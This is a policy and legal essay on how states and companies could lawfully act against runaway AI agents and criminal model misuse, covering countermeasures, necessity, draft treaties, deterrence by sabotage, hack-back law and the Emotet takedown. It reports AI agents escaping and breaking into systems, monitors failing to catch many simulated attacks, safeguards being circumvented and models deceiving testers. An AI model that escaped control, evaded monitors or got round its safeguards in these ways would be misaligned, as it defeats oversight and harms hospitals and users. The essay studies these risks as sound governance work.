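If a gang rents the servers, or nobody controls the agents, C's legal case against B must rest on B's own failure to act. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm other states. Most NATO members regard this duty as binding in cyberspace. Britain and the United States do not think it has become binding there yet. Both accept, however, that a victim of an armed attack may use force in a state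 that fails to stop the attackers. On their view, if B merely fails to stop harm that falls short of an armed attack, C may have no right to take countermeasures against it.

Because of the word "knowingly", it is useful for C to send B's government the server addresses and the evidence on the first day. This makes it much harder for B to say later that it did not know. However, C needs to be right about the breach, because a state that takes countermeasures on a mistaken belief that there was one may itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

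#### Acting on another state's behalf

C may have no specialists who can enter the servers, though its allies may have many. In May 2019 Estonia's president, Kersti Kaljulaid, argued that uninjured states should be able to take countermeasures in support of a state injured by a cyber operation. France rejected the idea in September 2019. Delerue found that by February 2025 eleven states had taken a position, and six of them clearly supported some version of the idea: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland.

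The eleven were not all discussing the same kind of countermeasure. Delerue distinguishes those a state takes at the victim's request from those it takes because the wrongdoer has broken a duty owed to all states, such as the ban on aggression. Ireland accepts countermeasures by states other than the victim only in limited cases, and mainly has in mind violations of the most fundamental rules. Failing to police a server farm is far less serious than aggression, so C's allies would probably have to rely on C's request.

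Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule is unfair to small states, which have the same rights as large ones but lack the means to use them. They add that an ally may help with self-defence, which is much more violent. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's final work on state responsibility, saw a danger that powerful states would use collective countermeasures as cover, and associated them with a history of "gunboat diplomacy". State practice does not settle the matter. Many governments have frozen Russian assets since 2022 without clearly stating their legal grounds, and Hofer (2025), in *Third-Party Countermeasures*, asks whether such ambiguous practice can create a rule. According to Delerue, no state has ever publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure.

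Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) takes a middle position. It argues that other states have no right to take countermeasures on C's behalf, but may help C take its own, as long as the help breaks no other rule. Allied engineers could map B's network, write the removal tool and sit beside C's staff while a C official gives the order. If an ally ran the tool from its own capital, the operation would look like the ally's own act. Estonia would accept such an operation, but France would not.

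Economic and diplomatic pressure raises fewer problems, since cutting aid, expelling diplomats or refusing visas is unfriendly but lawful. The coalition needs to justify a step as a countermeasure only if it breaks a trade agreement or another commitment to B.

### Necessity

A plea of necessity does not require a wrongdoer, so it fits runaway agents on an innocent host's servers better than the other grounds. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN General Assembly annexed to a resolution in 2001, sets strict conditions. A state may break an obligation if doing so is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril and does not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owes the obligation. A state that contributed to the peril cannot use the plea.

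In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker registered in Liberia, ran aground off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. When salvage failed, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested. The International Law Commission later cited the case as an example of necessity. The bombing resembles destroying a dangerous AI system that its owner has lost control of, except that the wreck had no one aboard and lay outside any state's territory. A raid on a data centre inside another state would be a use of force against that state, and most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse that.

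Courts read the conditions strictly. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea that environmental danger had forced it to abandon a joint dam project on the Danube, because the danger was uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with it. In the hospital case, C fails the "only way" test if the company in A can cut the agents off or B's police are willing to act in time. C has a strong claim if the whole model is on B's machines, ventilators are failing and nobody in B's government responds. Isolating three servers would do little damage to B's essential interests, unless B's own hospitals depend on them.

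A would be in a worse position than C. If A's government wanted to delete its own company's runaway agents from B's servers, B could reply that lax supervision in A had helped cause the emergency. Distant allies would also have to explain which of their essential interests was in danger. That would be easy during an internet-wide botnet, when nearly every state could point to the danger to its own hospitals.

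### Staying within national powers

The ten governments can do much of what they want at home, without relying on any of these arguments. The Proliferation Security Initiative, a loose partnership against trade in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, has worked this way since 2003. It grew out of a failure to stop a missile shipment in December 2002. Spanish forces stopped a ship off Yemen and found North Korean missiles under its cargo of cement, but the United States let the delivery go ahead because it had no legal ground to seize the missiles.

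President George W. Bush launched the initiative five months later with ten other countries, and more than 100 states have since endorsed its principles. It has no headquarters, budget or secretariat, and creates no new right to stop ships. Members promise to use the powers they already have, such as searching vessels in their own ports, boarding ships that fly their flag, and refusing suspicious flights. They share intelligence and hold exercises so that the right official in each country knows what to do.

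In October 2003, American and British intelligence had learned that the *BBC China* was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya's secret nuclear programme. The German government asked the ship's German owner to divert it to Italy, where officials removed the parts, so nobody had to board a foreign ship by force. People involved have disagreed about whether the Proliferation Security Initiative deserves the credit, but the method was the one its members had agreed to use.

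The United States added boarding agreements with eleven states, several of which have large merchant fleets under their flags. Under the agreement with Liberia, the United States may treat two hours without an answer as permission to board. States could agree on the same rule for servers, so that an unanswered request counts as permission to isolate a listed machine. If B had signed such an agreement, a slow reply from its duty officer would not prevent the isolation.

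Under an AI version of the initiative, A would order its company to suspend the agents in the hospital case, while the other members would search their own data centres for copies, close the accounts behind them and block traffic from B. The agents would lose most of their reach but would keep running in B if B stayed outside the initiative, just as members may not board a North Korean ship on the high seas without North Korea's consent. China never joined the original initiative and has questioned its legality.

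Police forces already cooperate like this against criminal networks. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a large botnet. German police then used the botnet's update system to send infected computers a file that removed the malware in April. Some of the computers must have been in countries that took no part, and no government appears to have made a serious protest. This is probably the best precedent for removing agents that have no operator, though it depended on the police controlling the servers that sent the botnet its instructions.

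### Article XII: authority granted in advance

Governments could also agree before an emergency that each may act against certain dangers. The most detailed draft of such an agreement for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. Its researchers believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. In November 2025 they published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a halt to progress towards ASI. No government has adopted it.

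Under Article XII of the draft, any party could decide on its own to take "Protective Actions". It would need credible evidence that a state or anyone else, inside or outside the treaty, was carrying out or about to carry out banned activities aimed at building or deploying ASI. The action would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Unless time was too short, the party would have to try milder steps first, such as sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It could then sabotage the project remotely, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is a weaker standard than the law of armed conflict already requires.

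The acting party would have to publish a statement at the start, or as soon as security allowed, giving its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to take territory, change a government or obtain resources. The action would end when the coalition certified that the banned work had ceased, when the target verifiably gave up or destroyed its chips, or when the acting party decided that the threat had passed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate or treat a measured action as aggression. An Executive Council would review each action afterwards. If it found the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could impose extra monitoring, require the acting state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions against that state.

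These terms are tighter than the Council's open-ended 1990 mandate on Iraq, especially the public statement and the exit conditions. But they would not help C's hospitals in most versions of the case, because the draft targets the creation of superintelligence and the research and computing that lead to it. A gang that attacks hospitals with an existing model may not have broken any of the draft's rules.

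#### Parties and non-parties

Between parties, Article XII would work as consent given in advance. A 1960 treaty on Cyprus is a discouraging precedent. In it, Cyprus accepted that Britain, Greece and Turkey could each act alone to restore its constitutional order if they could not agree on joint action. Turkey relied on this when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and its troops are still there. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force at all, since the Charter overrides treaties that conflict with it. MIRI's draft explicitly mentions military action, which removes the ambiguity about whether force is included but not the conflict with the Charter. A party that resists the action by force would also be showing fairly clearly that it no longer consents.

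Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. The United States and China could promise each other not to object if one of them bombed a data centre in a third country, but that promise would not make the bombing lawful. The third country could treat the bombing as an armed attack and defend itself. The draft treaty invokes self-defence to close this gap, which would require governments to accept that building a dangerous machine is equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to an attack. The Security Council's 1981 condemnation of Israel for bombing an Iraqi nuclear reactor is a precedent against this argument.

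MIRI's drafters and their allies answer with precedents. The If Anyone Builds It page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which accompanies a book by two of MIRI's leaders, cites the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The draft's commentary adds Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These cases show that powerful states take such action and that the world order survives it, but they are poor evidence of a legal right, because many governments called the open strikes illegal and nobody officially admitted to Stuxnet.

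The same page has a better, political argument. If leaders came to believe that superintelligence would kill them and their children, they would have no reason to build it and every reason to help stop others. A government that disagreed would hesitate to challenge a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. The difficulty arises before everyone is convinced. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) describes a plausible future in which one of the two leading powers is fairly confident of the danger, the other has enough doubt to pause, and some states and companies remain hostile. One side would then be using force because of a prediction that its target rejects.

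#### The United States and China as judges

The Executive Council's hardest case would be an action by one of its own leading members. Suppose China sabotaged a data centre in B, and the United States thought the evidence was weak. The council could ask for an explanation, which the draft requires China to give within five days. But the sabotage would be over, and China would be unlikely to vote for sanctions on itself. The draft requires consensus in the council for surprise inspections, so a member under suspicion could block one. If reviews of Protective Actions followed the same practice, the two leading powers would have something close to the veto they already have in the Security Council.

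The draft partly accepts this by letting the United States and China run their own verification alongside the treaty's technical body and giving both everything that body collects. Each would therefore judge the other on its own evidence, and the council's finding would matter mostly to smaller parties deciding whom to believe. Excluding the acting state and the target from the vote would be a simple improvement, but Washington and Beijing might refuse to sign on those terms.

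### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Other proposals aim to make intervention unnecessary by threatening it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that great powers would sabotage any rival's attempt to build a superintelligence that could dominate them. The sabotage would start with covert cyberattacks and perhaps end with strikes on data centres. Since each side would know this, neither would race for dominance. The three called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

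MAIM only partly resembles nuclear deterrence, because it threatens a strike before a rival's project succeeds rather than retaliation after an attack. The UN Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it, so a threat to bomb a data centre is unlawful if the bombing would be. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a bid for total dominance can itself count as an act of war, and that norms will change as governments understand the danger. They are predicting how the law will change, not describing current law.

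#### The escalation objection

Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, has made the fullest case against MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that neither would know when to strike, because progress comes in many small steps and spies cannot measure it reliably. Each side would grow more paranoid about the other, and a misreading could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also argues that rivals can see little of each other's progress.

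Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, so it is better that they discuss thresholds, agree on inspections and start with mild measures. They propose as a threshold the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They expect superintelligence to follow months or years later, which would leave time to respond. They also think red lines need not be exact, since the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without saying precisely what would provoke a nuclear response.

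The reply is persuasive that a government that fears a rival's project will consider sabotage whether or not anyone has named the idea. It is less convincing on thresholds. Everybody notices when a power grid fails, but the point at which human researchers stop contributing is reached inside a company's offices. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that outsiders can monitor a particular level of progress and interrupt it in time. A verified treaty is also feasible if that assumption holds, and the threats are most dangerous if it fails.

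#### Giving more states a switch

A 2026 proposal for a multi-sovereign version of deterrence would give more states the power to stop a project. An international organisation would move most of the world's advanced computing into a few monitored sites far from cities. A minority of member states, perhaps 30%, could vote to trigger remote off-switches at these sites. In extreme cases, a capable member could also destroy a site on its own. No great power could then use a veto to protect a dangerous project, and the states could check the organisation itself if someone took control of it.

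The off-switch is the easiest part to defend legally, because members would have agreed to it beforehand and using it would harm nobody outside the membership. It would not stop agents running on ordinary servers outside the monitored sites, as in the hospital attack.

The path to such an organisation is much more alarming. France, Britain and other willing states would announce deliberately vague limits and then put pressure on countries that refused to cooperate, including allies. The pressure could start with trade restrictions and rise to cyberattacks and then missile strikes on data centres. The proposal argues that a strike on American soil need not lead to nuclear war, because Ukraine has hit targets inside Russia without a nuclear response and France could retaliate in kind. But Ukraine was already fighting an invader, whereas France would be starting a war. The proposal's author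 is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

Mazarr would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other's programmes closely, keep up in AI development, and invest above all in resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also at RAND, similarly favour sturdier AI infrastructure and better defences over winning or slowing the race. Mazarr's proposal rests on the expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and it looks much less safe if AI begins to improve itself quickly. One advantage for C is that it could give its hospitals separate networks, offline copies of patient records and practice at working on paper without permission from B, the Security Council or anyone else.

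## When the intervener or the target is not a state

Companies have wide freedom to act on their own systems, but the law gives them very little freedom to act on anyone else's. A hospital can keep offline copies of its records, and a company can switch off its own AI system, without another party's consent because each is using its own property. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI each acted on their own systems without waiting for a government order.

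### What a company can do with its own systems

AI developers usually reserve the right in their contracts to suspend a customer or withdraw a model, so their main legal risk in doing so is a dispute with a paying customer. Hosting firms have similar rights over the machines they rent out. In the hospital case, C's quickest lawful remedy may be to phone the firm in B that owns the servers. The firm could suspend the customer under its terms of service within minutes, without any decision by B's government.

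Noticing the problem is harder. Since the July attack, OpenAI has used an AI monitor to read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff to dangerous behaviour, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's published tests are less reassuring. Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks against its monitoring, ten times each. Half of the attacks were never caught, and only eight were caught every time.

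A company can also let outsiders test its systems. The evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring with the company's agreement and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Anthropic has also published cases of misuse to warn others, including one in which a criminal let its Claude model choose which data to steal and how much ransom to demand.

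A developer's rights over a model do not entitle it to enter the computer where the model is running. If agents from the company in A have copied themselves to the servers in B, the company may not log in uninvited and delete them. It needs permission from whoever controls the servers. That permission is usually enough for private engineers, because computer-crime law punishes unauthorised access. Soldiers or police from A would need the consent of B itself.

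### The ban on hacking back

In the United States, the main obstacle is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to damage one by sending it code. The act covers practically every device on the internet and has no exception for self-defence. Victims can sue under it even if prosecutors do not bring charges. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay (2026), in *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations*, point out that most US states have similar laws, as do Britain, Germany and China. A company that hacks back across a border can therefore break the law in two countries. Few companies would want to risk prosecution, although federal prosecutors do not appear to have ever brought a case over counter-hacking.

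A company may still do a lot on its own network. It can set up decoy machines, slow an intruder down, or redirect malicious traffic to a harmless server. Some techniques operate partly outside that network. A beacon, for example, is code hidden in a file that reports the file's location after a thief copies it. The company plants the beacon on its own network, but the code runs on someone else's computer, and Cooper and colleagues think this may be illegal.

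The July incident is a good argument for the ban, even though the ban looks harsh when an attack is under way. If Hugging Face had struck back, it could easily have damaged the public services that the agents were using. It would also have been acting on a wrong guess about the attacker, and automating the counter-attack would have led it to act on that guess sooner.

### American plans to license private hacking

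Members of Congress have tried to loosen the ban since 2017. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which failed that year and again in 2019, would have given victims a defence against prosecution for certain measures outside their own networks. Newer bills would revive letters of marque, which governments once gave private ships to authorise attacks on enemy vessels. Most maritime powers renounced privateering in an 1856 declaration that the United States did not sign.

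The U.S. Senate's *Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act* would let the president commission private companies to disrupt or seize the foreign assets of listed attackers, using malware if necessary. Each company would have to post a bond and keep a log of its activities for five years, and could earn bounties from the money the operations recover. The bill bars lawsuits over anything a letter expressly authorises, but this would protect a company only in American courts. Members introduced it and a House version on 15 July 2026, and both went to the foreign affairs committees. PolicySoup's *S. 5000 (119th)* lists no further activity in the Senate. A similar proposal, the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025, is also with a House committee. All three bills will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January.

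On 12 August, without waiting for Congress, President Trump signed the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), which sets up a programme for private companies to hack foreign cybercrime groups on the government's behalf. The companies must pass vetting and sign a contract, which may require a bond of at least $1 million. They may propose targets, but officials from the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security must review each operation and approve it in writing. These officials may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law. If a company hits an American's computer by mistake, it must stop and report the mistake.

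A company that suffers an attack therefore still has no right to retaliate on its own. But Volz reports in *Trump gives green light to US companies to aim hacks at cybercriminals* that the memorandum breaks with decades of policy under both parties. A former senior intelligence official worried that the companies might be able to do things that the government's own agencies are not allowed to do.

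The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act exempts the lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work of government agencies. The programme depends on that exemption, and no court has decided whether it covers a contractor. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, adds that the memorandum leaves open how the programme will handle foreign hacking laws, lawsuits by third parties and insurance. The two departments had until 11 October to write the operating procedures, but those procedures cannot determine what a prosecutor in B may do if one of the company's engineers travels there.

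The programme would also be of little use against runaway AI. Its targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the United States, its people or its interests. Agents that escaped from an American laboratory are not foreign or, in any ordinary sense, a group. A gang attacking hospitals in C would qualify only if it also harmed Americans or American interests. Under the letters of marque, companies are paid from the money they recover, so they would earn nothing for removing agents that hold no money.

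### When a company's act counts as the state's

If the company in A breaks into B's servers on its own initiative, B can prosecute the people involved but usually has no claim against A for the intrusion itself. That changes if A's government was behind the intrusion. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) sets out the attribution rules, which come from the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility.

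Article 8 covers private parties acting on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control. If a minister tells the company to delete the agents from a listed server, that is an instruction, and A is responsible for the intrusion. Direction is looser and means the state guides the work without ordering each step. On the majority view, control means effective control, which requires the state to control the particular operation from beginning to end and be able to make it fail. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used a lower standard, overall control, for organised armed groups. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that this lower standard has become law for cyber operations.

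| The state's role | Is the state responsible? | If the company goes further than it was allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Its law gives the company governmental powers, which the company uses (Article 5) | Yes | Still responsible |
| It instructs the company (Article 8) | Yes, for what it asked for | Generally not responsible for the excess |
| It effectively controls the operation (Article 8) | Yes, for that operation | Depends on whether it controlled that part too |
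| Its leaders clearly adopt the act as the state's own afterwards (Article 11) | Yes, retroactively | Only for what they adopt |
| It approves, provides money or tools, or looks away | No, under these rules | Not responsible |

State A could still have broken a separate duty in the last case, for example by knowingly letting its territory serve as a base for attacks.

To use the exemption in American hacking law, the United States government has to show that the companies in its programme act under its control. The same evidence makes their operations abroad acts of the United States, so B could take countermeasures against the United States if an operation violated B's rights. Under the memorandum, officials must also assume that a criminal group does not belong to a foreign government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, the United States will have attacked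 another state through a contractor.

Suppose a participating company uses an AI agent for an approved operation, and the agent wipes a clinic's files on the same server. B would argue that the contract gave the company governmental powers, so the United States is responsible even for unauthorised damage. American lawyers would prefer Article 8, under which the government could say it never ordered the deletion. Chertoff warns companies that an agent that gets around its limits is acting outside government supervision, and this could leave the company to pay. The government and the company might then both deny responsibility to the clinic.

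These rules also apply when a home state orders a company to shut down a hosted model. The shutdown may count as the state's own act, but this rarely matters, because a state does not normally break an international obligation by ordering a company to switch off its own service.

### Companies acting together

A developer can stop its own model, but a criminal whose account it closes may open another with a competitor an hour later, so companies have good reason to warn each other. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members, by then including Amazon and Meta, announced that they had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reports that later that year Anthropic planned to share through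 the forum its method for blocking conversations about nuclear weapons, which it had developed with a US government agency.

The forum cannot order a member to do anything. Its members in 2025 were also all American, so it offered no obvious way to warn a Chinese developer that a gang was using its model.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies are mostly about preventing accidents and include little about working together afterwards. In an emergency, companies would discuss their plans for the first time, or act without knowing what others meant to do. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. A company might also post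 a bond that it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

Such plans would have helped in July if OpenAI and Hugging Face had each learned from them whom to call and what the other would do. The most detailed plans would also help an attacker, and Mengesha accepts that access to them might have to be restricted. Even then, companies may be reluctant to file honest plans, because a regulator could enforce a precise promise.

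#### Competition law

Competition law mostly allows warnings, but a joint decision to cut somebody off is riskier. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as group boycotts. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against a guild of dress designers whose members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild argued that it was only stopping theft, but the Court objected to private firms acting as judges and enforcers. In 1978 the Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding was lawful because it protected public safety.

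If four AI companies agree to stop serving a start-up because its agents look dangerous, the start-up, which may also be a competitor, could sue for three times its losses. The companies could reply that a short suspension, based on published criteria and open to appeal, is very different from a scheme to protect prices. They might well win, since American courts now condemn boycotts automatically only in fairly narrow circumstances. European law also permits some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, but the companies must judge for themselves whether theirs qualifies, and they risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong. A lawyer with an hour to decide would probably advise each company to read the warning and make its own decision.

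The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 supports that advice. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats or help each other deal with them, but it expressly does not permit boycotts. A report that a model has started deceiving its testers may not count as a cyber threat if nothing further has happened. Congress has let the law lapse more than once, and in September 2026 Chertoff expected another short extension, to 11 December.

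Governments could remove much of this uncertainty in advance. Under the Defense Production Act, the US president can sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used such an agreement for medical supplies in 2020. That spring, the antitrust agencies promised to answer companies' questions about joint pandemic projects within seven days. A similar agreement for AI could let developers jointly suspend a listed account for 72 hours while officials reviewed the evidence.

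#### Pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed a scheme called coordinated pausing. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its work and tell the others, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once they understood the danger and had suitable safeguards. The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, a shared auditor or a law. Alaga and Schuett recognised that competition law might obstruct the scheme, especially if it rested on a contract.

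No such scheme has come into force, but the idea has gained powerful supporters. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option of slowing AI development. It would not pause alone because less cautious companies could catch up, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted laboratories to be able to verify that their rivals had stopped. In late July, employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown. Notebookcheck counted 1,293 names, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A pause on research would not stop agents already attacking a hospital, but it could keep several companies from building a more dangerous model while they worked out how the first one had escaped.

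#### The cryptography statement

The nearest thing to a coordinated pause began privately in the second half of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks and protects codes, reportedly asked companies to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted any further work limited to a small team that coordinated with it.

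On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet while testing unreleased models, and had promptly reported them to the US government. They said they saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They would not publish their methods or a timetable of new discoveries, according to ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI*.

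The statement announced no pause, and reports conflict on whether there was one. AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the statement to mean that the companies were still running encryption tests, because it said that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) says Reuters reported a day later that both companies and Google had paused at the NSA's request. According to Reuters, Google's work had almost stopped in November, and Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Both accounts could be true if the companies stopped looking for new attacks but continued to test their safeguards.

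The NSA is also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency the first look at important findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would become binding or who would enforce them.

The NSA's request apparently stopped research at three companies without a published order. If each company just did as the NSA asked, there may have been no agreement between competitors. But official encouragement does not necessarily protect companies from antitrust liability. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court said that officials' tacit approval would not have made price-fixing lawful. For a longer pause, the companies would be wise to ask for a written order or a formal agreement.

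Secrecy is a problem for everyone who relies on the affected systems. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained about having to make security decisions based on rumours from "whisper networks". Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that foreign companies would do the research that American ones could not. That is a strong objection to a permanent ban, but even a pause of a few months would give banks and software companies time to start replacing vulnerable systems.

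### How police took down Emotet

Companies and governments can already lawfully act together across borders against a criminal network, as they did against Emotet in 2021. Emotet infected Windows computers through email attachments, and its operators then sold access to other criminals, who often installed ransomware. Between April 2020 and January 2021 it infected more than 1.6 million computers.

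German investigators had been working on the case since 2018. They traced servers in several countries and asked the authorities there for help. Europol, the EU's police agency, brought the investigators together, and its judicial counterpart, Eurojust, helped prosecutors with the legal requests between countries. Neither agency can issue a warrant or seize a server, so each country had to act under its own law.

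Two of Emotet's three main servers were in the Netherlands, where police may hack into suspects' computers with a judge's permission. German police seized 17 servers, and Ukrainian police raided the homes of suspected operators. The FBI worked with foreign partners, but the US Justice Department stressed that foreign officers, not FBI agents, had replaced the malware on the servers abroad.

The file that police used to remove Emotet reached infected computers in late January, when the computers contacted Emotet's servers for updates. It immediately cut off the criminals' access and directed the computers to servers under police control, then deleted the malware in April. Nobody had obtained a warrant in every country with an infected computer, but governments apparently accepted this because the file did very little and the computers' owners were victims. They might have been less willing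 to accept a file that also copied documents.

Private companies did much of the less visible work. Security firms and volunteers had spent years mapping the network, and hosting providers checked their machines after warnings from the police. The FBI gave Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether criminals have their details, about 4.3 million email addresses that Emotet had collected.

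Emotet came back in November 2021, about ten months after the takedown, when another botnet, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. By the following spring, researchers had counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries. The police had seized the servers but had not arrested everyone who knew how to rebuild them. Operations against AI agents should therefore plan the second and third takedowns from the start. Europol has done this since 2024 with Operation Endgame, a continuing campaign that attacks several networks at once and publicly names suspects.

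### Microsoft's civil court orders

TrickBot had survived an earlier takedown by a private company. In October 2020 Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for an order against TrickBot's unknown operators, arguing that they were damaging its customers' computers and infringing its copyright by using its code. The judge ordered American hosting companies to disable the servers listed in the order. Microsoft worked with partners abroad to disable the rest, and within days it reported that 94% of TrickBot's critical infrastructure was offline. A year later TrickBot was still strong enough to revive Emotet.

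Microsoft has used this method since 2010. It first goes to court without telling the defendants, so that they cannot move their servers. A judge reads the evidence, and Microsoft normally has to post security in case the order turns out to be wrong. The order then requires the companies that manage the defendants' web addresses or servers to redirect or disconnect them. It adds a judge's authority to steps these companies can already take with their own equipment, but gives Microsoft no right to hack anyone.

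Mistakes still happen. In June 2014 Microsoft gained control of 23 web domains belonging to No-IP, a small company whose service criminals were abusing. Microsoft's systems could not handle all the legitimate traffic, so millions of innocent users lost their connections. Microsoft returned the domains within days and settled with the company. No-IP said it would have blocked the criminals if Microsoft had asked.

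In December 2024 Microsoft used the method in an AI case. A group with members in several countries had stolen customers' login keys for Microsoft's hosted AI service, got round its safeguards and sold access to others, some of whom made fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A Virginia court let Microsoft seize a website central to the scheme. The method works very well against people who misuse a hosted model, but an American order binds only people and companies within the court's reach. In the hospital case, a judge in A could cut off web addresses managed there, but somebody would have to persuade the hosting firm or a judge in B to act against the servers themselves.

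### Where the botnet analogy stops

Police were able to remove Emotet from infected computers because those computers kept checking for instructions. A downloaded open-weight model doesn't need outside instructions and can run offline. Its developer cannot withdraw access or update the safeguards, as Amodei points out in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Supporters of open models see this as a strength, because no single company can decide who uses them.

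The cases also differ because the owners of computers infected with Emotet had not chosen to have it, so removing it helped them. Most people who have GLM-5.2 on their computers downloaded it on purpose and use it lawfully, as Hugging Face did in July. Deleting every copy would mean searching the computers of a huge number of innocent people to stop one gang, which could keep a spare copy on a memory stick.

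Governments can still act against the gang's machines, accounts and members. A cloud company can refuse to run the gang's agents, and a platform can take down a particularly dangerous modified version of the model to slow its spread. A large model also needs expensive hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would work only with a valid licence. Withholding the licence could in principle switch off even a copied model. But the system would have to resist skilled attackers, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree on it. It would also give whoever issued the licences enormous power over other people's computers.

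The other possibility is to test models before anyone can download them. Anthropic argues that the most capable models should face such tests whether they are open or closed, and that the tests would have to be global, with the Chinese government's participation. Critics such as Sacks suspect that the large companies want rules that will keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, since closed developers would gain from restrictions on free rivals. But whatever their motives, a mistake is much easier to reverse with a hosted model than with one people have downloaded.

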